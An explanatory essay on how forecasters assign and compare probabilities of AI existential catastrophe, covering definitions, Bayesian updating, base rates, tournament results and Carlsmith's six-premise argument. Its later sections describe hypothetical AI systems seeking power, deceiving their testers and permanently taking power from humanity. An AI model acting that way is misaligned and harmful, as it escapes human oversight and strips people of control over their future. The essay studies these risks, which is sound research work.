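# Assigning, comparing and revising the probabilities of AI existential-risk scenarios

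## Scenarios, outcomes and subjective probabilities

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Researchers and forecasters often estimate its probability, informally called P(doom), and their estimates vary widely. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 ended at 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. Neither side had past cases to count, so each figure is a judgement. A reader needs to know which event each figure refers to and what kind of quantity it is before asking who judged better.

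### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, including its control over its own future. The usual form of this idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) distinguishes disasters from which humanity can recover from those that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Humanity could recover from a world war fought with conventional weapons, or from a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) divides the unrecoverable disasters into extinction, permanent stagnation before technology matures, a technologically mature future that is irremediably bad, and a good start that later developments ruin.

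In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) finds that extinction alone, though a simpler test for existential catastrophe, is both too narrow and too broad. It leaves out a nuclear war whose survivors never again rise above subsistence, and a worldwide tyranny that uses advanced technology to hold power permanently. It includes the case where *Homo sapiens* disappears by evolving into equally intelligent and sentient successors, which need not be a catastrophe. Permanence is also a matter of degree. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship with about a 1% chance of falling before humanity dies out. She still wants to count it as an existential catastrophe, which seems right, because hardly any event would qualify if the slightest chance of recovery ruled it out.

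A death toll alone does not determine whether an event is an existential catastrophe. Bostrom borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit between a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between these two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the second also destroys all the history that might have followed. The first war would be the worst event on record, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt.

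"AI takeover" describes who ends up holding power, and either it or existential catastrophe can occur without the other. A human dictatorship using AI could ruin the future with no AI in charge. Greaves allows that a takeover by AI systems might not be a catastrophe if they had lives worth having or created others who did. Under the definition given above, however, a permanent takeover is an existential catastrophe because it removes humanity's control over its own future. A takeover that people later reverse and recover from does not meet that definition.

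*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes extinction, near-extinction, loss of autonomy and loss of control. It counts the first three, but not the fourth, as humanity failing to survive. Suppose a forecaster puts each possible future in the worst of these categories that fits, and gives the categories the following invented probabilities.

| What happens to humanity | Probability | Total so far |
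|---|---|---|
| Extinction: nobody is left | 2% | 2% |
| Near-extinction: the population shrinks drastically over thousands of years | 1% | 3% |
| Loss of autonomy: AI systems are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices | 4% | 7% |
| Loss of control: AI systems hold political power, but people still largely run their private lives | 5% | 12% |

A person with one set of beliefs could honestly give four different answers to "what is your P(doom)?", depending on what they count as doom. Cappelen and colleagues would answer 7%. Someone who also counts permanent loss of political control could answer as high as 12%. Cappelen and colleagues also define catastrophe, which covers cases in which AI systems kill millions of people or more. This category doesn't match the table's rows, because it includes disasters from which humanity recovers, which appear in no row, and excludes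 a loss of autonomy in which nobody dies.

### Two forecasters who both say "10%"

A scenario is a described course of events that leads to an existential catastrophe or avoids one. In one scenario from Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks, someone asks a badly programmed superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the matter of the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing that person in the process. The scenario doesn't specify the year, the builder or the problem, so many detailed histories fit it, and its probability is the sum of theirs. Adding a detail can only remove histories, so "an AI system built by a private company kills everyone by 2050" cannot be more probable than "an AI system kills everyone by 2050", even if it is easier to picture.

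The horizon is the date by which the event must have happened, and a later horizon can only add histories in which the event occurs. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about 2100, while Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. Two people who both say "10%" may therefore mean different things, such as extinction by 2050 and a loss of autonomy at any time in the next three thousand years. In interviews, people often specify the event or the horizon only partly. According to Futurism, Paul Christiano, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said on a podcast that he saw perhaps a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. That event is narrower than takeover and broader than extinction by takeover, and the quoted remark includes no date.

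Probabilities that seem to conflict can belong to a single consistent view. The sceptics in the 2023 exercise gave a median of 0.12% for an AI existential catastrophe by 2100, but a median of 30% for severe harm to humanity from AI within a thousand years. These are group medians, so perhaps no individual held exactly this pair of numbers. The second question counted major declines in population and very low self-reported well-being as well as extinction. If the sceptics' yearly risk up to 2100 continued unchanged, 0.12% over 77 years would grow to only about 1.5% over a millennium. The rest of the difference has to come from the broader definition of harm or from a higher yearly risk after 2100. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, against 2045 for the worried group, which suggests that they expect the danger to come later. On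 the thousand-year question the worried group's median was 40%, close to the sceptics' 30%, even though the two groups' medians for existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 160.

Clearer definitions would resolve only part of the dispute. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They cite one survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a 69-year difference due to the choice of target. They also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when the definition is fixed. The 20% and 0.12% estimates are an example, since both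 groups were answering the same question with the same date.

### Probability as degree of belief

An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire from a long record of how often houses burn. An event that has never happened has no such record, so its probability has to mean how strongly a person believes that it will happen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bostrom adds a standard, which is the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available. Other people can then criticise a subjective probability as too high or too low for the evidence.

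A subjective probability depends on what people know as well as on how the world is. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because people at the time had some reason for doubt and had to decide with the knowledge they had.

Betting odds express the strength of a belief as a number. Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so 5% is 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. Somebody who is 5% confident that an event will happen should regard as fair a bet that wins $19 if it happens and loses $1 if it does not, because the expected gain equals the expected loss. Bets also expose inconsistent probabilities. A person who gives 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1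 if it stays dry. She would lose 20 cents whatever the weather.

A bet on extinction can only be imaginary. Bostrom remarks that only a fool would make one, since nobody could collect. A forecaster can instead estimate her degree of belief by imagining an urn with 100 balls, 5 of them red, and asking herself whether extinction is more or less likely than drawing a red ball. If they seem equally likely to her, her degree of belief is about 5%.

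### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

Many claims about AI risk are conditional. The conditional probability P(A|B) is the probability of A on the supposition that B is true. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI ever appears, a 25% chance that it destroys humanity if it appears, and no chance that weaker systems do so. Her overall probability that AI destroys humanity is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5%. She can tell one interviewer "25%" and another "5%" without changing her mind, because the first figure is conditional on extremely powerful AI appearing and the second is not.

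That multiplication is the chain rule: P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A|B). It extends to any number of events, as long as each new probability supposes all the earlier events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the point with a castaway who could be rescued by either of two shipping companies. She stays stranded only if both fail to send a boat. The probability of this is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. If each company has a 50% chance of failing and the failures are independent, she stays stranded with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. But a storm could keep both boats in port. In that case, learning that the first company had failed would make a storm more likely, and might raise the second's chance of failing to 80%. Her probability of staying stranded would then be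 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, even though each company's overall chance of failing is still 50%.

The chain rule also governs how a belief should change with new evidence. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. The rule gives P(H and E) in two ways, as P(H) × P(E|H) and as P(E) × P(H|E), so the two products are equal. The same goes for not-H. Dividing the equation for H by the equation for not-H removes P(E) and leaves Bayes' rule in odds form:

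P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)]

The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

A traveller thinks there is a 10% chance that the railway has cancelled her train, which is odds of 1 to 9. Five minutes before departure, she finds the platform empty. She would expect an empty platform 60% of the time if the train were cancelled and 10% of the time if it were running, so the likelihood ratio is 6. Multiplying her odds by 6 gives 6 to 9, or 40%. Had she started at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, her new odds would be 6 to 99, a little under 6%. Two people can therefore agree on the likelihood ratio and still reach very different probabilities, because their initial probabilities were very different.

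### Why nobody can easily keep score

A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on hundreds of days is well calibrated at that level if it rains on about a tenth of them. The probability of an AI existential catastrophe cannot be checked against such a record, because the catastrophe would be a single event, perhaps decades or centuries away. Bostrom points out that humanity cannot learn about such disasters by trial and error.

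Sarma and colleagues describe a milder form of the same problem in forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. None of those forecasts has resolved, and people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. They also find no empirical basis for weighing AI researchers' knowledge of the field against the skill of forecasters with strong track records on other questions. They cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analyzed 95 predictions about AI timelines and could not distinguish the experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

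Even by 2100, observers would learn less than one might hope about which estimate was better. The sceptics give a 99.88% probability to the century ending without a catastrophe, and the worried group gives 80%. That outcome would therefore favour the sceptics by a likelihood ratio of about 1.25, moving an observer who began with even odds to roughly 56% to 44%. If AI kills everyone, the ratio would be about 167 in favour of the worried group, but nobody would be left to use it. Some catastrophes would leave survivors, but it follows from Greaves's discussion of permanence that people living under a new and apparently unshakeable tyranny could not be certain that it would last.

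Questions with nearer dates are a partial substitute. Most of those in the 2023 exercise resolve by 2030, though Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a forecaster's success on them should increase trust in her forecasts about 2100. For now, anyone assessing one of these probabilities has to examine the reasoning behind it. How should a forecaster set a probability for something without precedent? How can she compare the probabilities of scenarios that may overlap or share causes? And when should an argument, or another person's different estimate, change hers?

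## Starting from base rates and comparisons with other risks

Forecasters often begin an unfamiliar question with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. They choose a reference class, a set of past cases they treat as similar, and count how many had the outcome in question. They then adjust the result for whatever makes the new case different. An insurer estimating one driver's chance of a crash might start from all drivers in the same city, then narrow the class to those of the same age with the same type of car. An AI catastrophe could belong to several reference classes, which lead to first estimates that differ by a factor of thousands.

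### Three candidate classes

People have invented thousands of technologies, and none has ended humanity. Because a count of zero does not justify a probability of zero, statisticians sometimes use Laplace's rule of succession. If an outcome occurred in s of n past cases, the rule puts its probability in the next case at (s + 1)/(n + 2). For 1,000 technologies and no extinctions, this is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. The estimate depends on which technologies are counted. A forecaster who thinks advanced AI resembles only those that remade the world economy or could kill millions might count ten, which gives 1/12, or about 8%.

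The absence of past human extinctions is also weaker evidence of low risk than it looks. If a disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so people will always find that humanity has survived so far, even if the risk was high. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) discuss this effect, called the "anthropic shadow", in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*.

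Species extinctions are a second possible reference class. Nearly all the species that ever lived have died out, which suggests that humanity eventually will too, but the same class implies a low risk over a single century. If a mammal species typically lasts about a million years, its chance of dying out in any given century is about 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. A forecaster could also narrow the class to species that had to live alongside a more intelligent one. Every other human species that shared the planet with *Homo sapiens* has died out, but rats and pigeons have done well.

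A third class is encounters between unequal powers. Spanish invaders destroyed the Aztec and Inca empires, while Japan and Siam faced much stronger European states and kept their independence. If a forecaster listed ten such encounters and found that the weaker side lost its self-government in seven, Laplace's rule would give 8/12, or about 67%. Many colonised countries later became independent, so the figure would be much lower if she counted only permanent losses, and lower still if she counted only peoples who died out.

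She does not have to choose a single class. Suppose she thinks that AI will turn out to be either like an ordinary technology, with a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe, or like an encounter with a stronger power, with a 67% chance. If she gives the second possibility a weight of 10%, her estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 67%, or about 6.8%. She would need a weight of about 30% to reach 20%, the worried group's median in the 2023 exercise, and about 0.03% to reach the sceptics' 0.12%. Her estimate depends almost entirely on this weight, which she cannot get by counting past cases.

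### The argument that no class is good enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that this problem makes the numbers useless for government. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, say that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by induction from past frequencies, by deduction from a trusted model, or by appeal to her own judgement. Their case against induction runs roughly as follows:

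1. A past frequency is a good guide to a new event only so far as similar processes produce both.
2. The main uncertainties about an AI catastrophe are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it.
3. The past cases that forecasters have proposed, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, reveal nothing about either.
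4. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a risk must be able to justify its estimate of that risk to them.
5. So no base rate for AI catastrophe can justify such a restriction.

It is hard to dispute that estimates are more reliable when past cases closely resemble the event being forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a spectrum from coin tosses, through car accidents, where estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data chosen, to political events such as a Greek exit from the euro. The psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit could be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor place AI catastrophe even further along the spectrum, but they accept that the difference is one of degree.

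If the relevance of past cases is a matter of degree, the claim that they provide no evidence is too strong. The record of industrial accidents is some evidence of how carefully companies handle dangerous systems, and the record of conquest is some evidence of how a much stronger party treats a weaker one. This evidence is too weak to settle whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, and that weakness is enough for Narayanan and Kapoor's purpose. But their requirement of public justification is a principle about legitimate government, so it doesn't stop a private person from using a rough estimate. They also say that companies and other private decision makers may find such forecasts helpful.

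Deduction works for one existential risk, asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Researchers can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind those estimates far more tenuous than those used for asteroids, and the comparison doesn't address loss of control.

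That leaves judgement, and they call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the spread of answers in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters (generalists with top records on short-range questions) debated such risks for four months without materially changing each other's estimates.

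Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions is little help in judging whether her estimate for a very unlikely event is accurate. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the two with the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and with the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The cautious forecaster is wrong only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%, and each error barely worsens her score. Averaged over all events, her disadvantage is on the order of 0.01², or 0.0001, on the logarithmic score and 0.01³ on the Brier score. Differences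 that small are hard to distinguish from luck, so an observer would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure of seeing the better one ahead on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, they would score identically on every event above 1%, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough on either score. If all the questions had true probabilities below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. So overestimation of rare events is detectable in principle. It is harder to find a thousand rare events that resolve soon and resemble an AI catastrophe closely enough for success on them to be evidence of accuracy about AI risk, which is again the reference class problem.

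Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who already fear AI are more likely to join the communities that make these forecasts, and the logarithmic score infinitely penalises giving 0% to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to err upwards. They set aside possible reasons for underestimation because they place the burden of proof on those who would restrict AI. In a reply to the essay, Aryeh Englander asked how, if forecasts are this unreliable, they could be confident that restricting AI development would increase existential risk. This is a good objection, because an argument that nobody can estimate a risk doesn't support a low estimate either. Narayanan and Kapoor's other recommendation, to choose policies that help across a range of risk levels and do some good even if the risk is negligible, is easier to defend. Englander accepts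 it but wants those policies to help if the risk is high as well.

In another reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of numbers. She argues that the alternative is phrases such as "very unlikely", which people interpret very differently. Numbers also show what would change someone's mind. She imagines one person who puts AI existential risk at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who gives such an attack a 1% chance, would raise their estimate to one in a thousand, while the other, who gives it an 80% chance, would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

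The sceptic's numbers in this example are inconsistent. Multiplying a 1% chance of the attack by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe after it gives one in 100,000, which is ten times her overall estimate. Either her overall estimate must rise or her estimate after an attack should be no more than one in 10,000. The inconsistency supports Hickman's case, since nobody could have found it if the two people had said "extremely unlikely" and "quite possible".

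Hickman gives the example of the Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. The forecast was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and about 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion, when some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. This shows that a crowd can usefully forecast an unusual event when evidence arrives every day. Forecasters of AI catastrophe do not get evidence that often, and one success is weak evidence about the accuracy of estimates near 1%.

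### What each method can deliver

Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that quantify existential hazards. They sorted the methods used in those sources, and some that nobody had yet tried on such hazards, into ten kinds. They rated each kind on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication.

| Method | What the researcher does | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
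|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reasons from humanity's place in history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Extends past frequencies with simple assumptions | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Maps the failures that could combine into a disaster | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Also models how the failures depend on each other | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
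| Adapted large-scale models | Reuses, for example, a climate or pandemic model | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Gives a personal estimate | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Takes the median or average of many estimates | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinion | Gives some people's estimates more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Has experts train, exchange reasons and revise | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
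| Prediction markets | Lets people trade on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

All the review's sources on AI relied on subjective opinion. Estimates for hazards with more data were not always more reliable. Two analyses of the chance that research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic used the same simple model, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

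Analytical arguments are the weakest method on the list. The best known is the doomsday argument, which uses how long humanity has existed, or how many people have lived so far, to estimate how long humanity is likely to last. Its users have reached very different answers, including a 20% chance that humanity will not survive the next century. Beard and colleagues still allow that such reasoning can supply a starting probability, which matters more than usual when later evidence is sparse.

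In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), a reply to the review, Baum argues that the ten methods involve a trade-off between ease of use and quality. He also observes that decision makers often care less about the final number than about the analysis behind it. A fault tree can show an engineer which safeguard would block the most routes to disaster even if she distrusts every probability in it, whereas an opinion survey can't. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard and colleagues accept the trade-off but think that researchers could easily improve both ease of use and quality. According to their original review, for example, a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few of those who published subjective estimates reported having had any.

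### Comparing AI with other existential risks

A forecaster who cannot find a base rate for AI can still estimate how much more or less dangerous it is than another threat. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risks of existential catastrophe from different threats over the following hundred years. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, compared the ratios between some of Ord's figures with the ratios between the superforecasters' figures in the 2022 tournament.

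| Source of risk | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters' median: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% (1 in 10) | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | about 3% (1 in 30) | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 0.074% |

The columns measure slightly different things, since existential catastrophe includes more than extinction and Ord's horizon ends about twenty years later. These differences cannot easily explain why nuclear war and engineered pandemics change order. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is about 33 times his estimate for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' median for nuclear war is 7.4 times their median for engineered pandemics. Both rank AI first, but Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, compared with about 5 times for the superforecasters.

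A forecaster who thinks AI is 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe can check that ratio against her other beliefs. Because AI's probability cannot exceed 100%, nuclear war's cannot exceed 1%. Leaving aside any overlap between the two risks, the ratio also implies that reducing the risk from AI by a hundredth, say from 10% to 9.9%, would do as much good as eliminating the risk from nuclear war. On the superforecasters' figures, AI risk would have to fall by almost a fifth to achieve the same. If a crisis between nuclear powers led her to double her estimate for nuclear war, she would have to double her estimate for AI too or give up the ratio.

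The two estimates must also be based on the same assumption about precautions. Beard and colleagues generally assume that people will keep reducing risks about as much as they do now. A forecaster who assumes this for nuclear war but imagines AI companies abandoning all safety work will get a ratio that reflects the mismatch.

Combining one person's ratio with another's base figure is risky. Ord rates AI as 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, and applying that ratio to the superforecasters' 0.074% for nuclear war gives 7.4% for AI. He rates AI as 3 times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, and applying that ratio to their 0.01% for engineered pandemics gives 0.03%. The two results differ by a factor of nearly 250, though both combine the same two sets of opinions. Modest errors in the estimates also compound. If each of Ord's figures could be three times too high or too low, AI might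 be anything from 27 times as dangerous as engineered pandemics to a third as dangerous. Comparison works best within one person's beliefs, where it can expose an estimate that the person would abandon after seeing what it implied.

### Percentages against odds

In a public survey attached to the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% for the graduates, 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts.

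In a follow-up survey, the institute first showed people from the same sample ten events with their probabilities, including tails on a fair coin (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe. The median for human extinction before 2100 fell from 5% (1 in 20) to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% (1 in 50) to 1 in 30 million. These are drops by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

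One explanation is that people overstate small risks when they answer in percentages. They mostly see percentages in settings such as elections, where the chances lie between about 5% and 95%, so somebody who thinks extinction is possible but remote may write 1% or 2% because it feels like the bottom of the scale. People hear "one in a million" in connection with lotteries and freak accidents. If this explanation is right, the odds format let people express a belief they already had.

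Alternatively, the examples may have lowered the answers. A person who has just read about lightning and future presidents has several very small numbers in mind, and may pick a value for X near them without thinking about extinction. A reader of the institute's announcement suggested that this would have a larger effect than switching to odds. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its results cannot separate the two explanations.

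Other readers proposed experiments to separate the effect of the examples from that of the answer format. Researchers might show one group the same rare events as percentages, with death by lightning at about 0.0003%, and ask for a percentage. They might show another group odds for familiar events only, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five or a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident, and ask for odds. If only the first group's answers fell by orders of magnitude, the examples would be responsible. The reverse result would point to the use of percentages.

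Whichever explanation is right, many respondents probably had no settled probability in mind. Both the graduates' 5% and the 1 in 15 million are therefore poor evidence of how likely the public considers extinction. However, the ratio between the two medians hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all extinction in the first survey and 50% in the second. A single pair of medians cannot establish a rule, but it suggests that people may hold steadier views about how risks compare than about how large they are.

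It is unclear how far the result extends to experts. A member of the Forecasting Research Institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent in probability than the public. The reader who had raised the issue agreed but asked how much less. If the odds wording lowered the superforecasters' answers by only three orders of magnitude, their 0.38% estimate for AI would become about 1 in 260,000. The staff member's reasons are plausible, but nobody in the exchange could cite a test on experts.

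Psychologists have long known that people misjudge tiny probabilities. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, written with the institute, explains that people usually treat a very small chance as zero, but overweight it once someone asks them to think about it. The institute planned to test whether good forecasters could judge such chances consistently, and whether they could judge them accurately in simulated worlds where researchers know the true answer. It also considered asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one. Stan Pinsent, replying to Morris, suggested that forecasters first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow the range.

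A forecaster can make the same comparisons herself. An estimate of 1 in 30 million implies that extinction from AI by 2100 is a third as likely as a random newborn becoming president, while an estimate of 2% implies that it is twice as likely as dying in a car accident over a lifetime. A forecaster who has given both estimates will have to withdraw at least one.

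## Multiplying the steps that lead to catastrophe

A forecaster who cannot find a good comparison can break the event into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply the results. The best-known attempt to do this for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The paper estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

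### Six premises

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, political strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. And they understand what gaining power over people would let them do. Such a system could seek power without any hostility, because money, computers and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith gives a probability to each of six premises, supposing each time that the earlier ones are true:

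1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. People will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do, but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
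5. Their power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six figures gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%, a total he later raised to more than 10%.

He has some doubt about incentives because collections of specialised tools, none of which plans for itself, might do most of the work people want done. He puts the third premise below even odds partly because developers will test their systems and will suffer if those systems misbehave. A system could deceive its testers, but only if it had the right kind of goals and nobody caught it. If the third premise is true, however, people will be building systems that are both dangerous and tempting to use, so he thinks serious damage is more likely than not. He doesn't go higher than 65% because he expects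 smaller failures to come first and give people a chance to react. He gives the fifth premise 40% because $1 trillion is only about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of defeating humanity, though a world that had failed to prevent that much damage might also fail to prevent worse.

### Where the superforecasters disagree

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to review the argument and give their own probabilities. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the medians of their final forecasts from May 2023.

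| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters' median | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives to build them are strong | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
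| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to twice Carlsmith's. They think it more likely than he does that dangerous systems will become possible, that people will be tempted to build them, and that making them safe will be hard. But Carlsmith's figures for the last three premises multiply to 25% and the superforecasters' to 0.5%, so his overall product is about 25 times theirs. They differ most on whether a trillion-dollar failure would grow into the defeat of humanity, for which his figure is eight times theirs.

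Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that even Carlsmith's 40% is too low here. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, because AI may pass quickly through the range between the two. He also doubts that people would learn from a narrow escape. He predicted that even after COVID-19 cost trillions of dollars, governments would not stop the research most likely to create new pandemic viruses. In his replies, Carlsmith pointed to the backlash against nuclear power after the much smaller accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He thought that an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and even threats of war against countries that broke them. Soares agreed that such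 a disaster might be enough, but expected AI to skip that stage. Carlsmith was considering whether his figure for the fifth premise should reflect a closer link between trillion-dollar damage and total defeat.

Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as largely a question of ethics, since someone might think that the AI systems in charge would create a good future. If any permanent loss of human control counts as an existential catastrophe, the premise is true by definition. Setting its probability to 100% for everyone makes Carlsmith's estimate 5.4% and the superforecasters' 0.5%. This narrows the gap between them from a factor of 25 to 10, without anyone changing a forecast about what AI will do.

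The 0.2% in the table is also lower than the superforecasters' median answer of 1% when they were asked for the probability that all six premises are true. The product of the medians for each step can differ from the median for all the steps together. Suppose three people judge two steps, answering 20% and 80%, 80% and 20%, and 20% and 20%. The median for each step is 20%, and the product of the medians is 4%, but two of the three people believe the chance of both steps is 16%. The superforecasters also gave a median 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a median 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Those two medians multiply to 2.4%, but for a later date and a less specific course of events than the six premises describe.

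### Which premises AI progress has overtaken

Progress since 2021 has removed much of the doubt about the first two premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects expected arrival dates for transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The dates range from 2027 to 2047, and the median Metaculus forecast in April 2026 was 2032. AI could still arrive much later than expected, but all of these dates fall decades before 2070. Carlsmith's systems need to surpass people only at some important tasks, so they should arrive no later than transformative AI, and his 65% is now hard to defend. His 80% for incentives also looks low, because companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out work for their users.

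Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the others unchanged raises Carlsmith's product from 5.1% to 9.9%, but adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the product of the superforecasters' medians. More capable AI therefore does little by itself to settle the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters, which is mostly about what happens after something goes wrong.

If AGI arrives earlier, the later premises may also become more likely, because there would be less time to prepare. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

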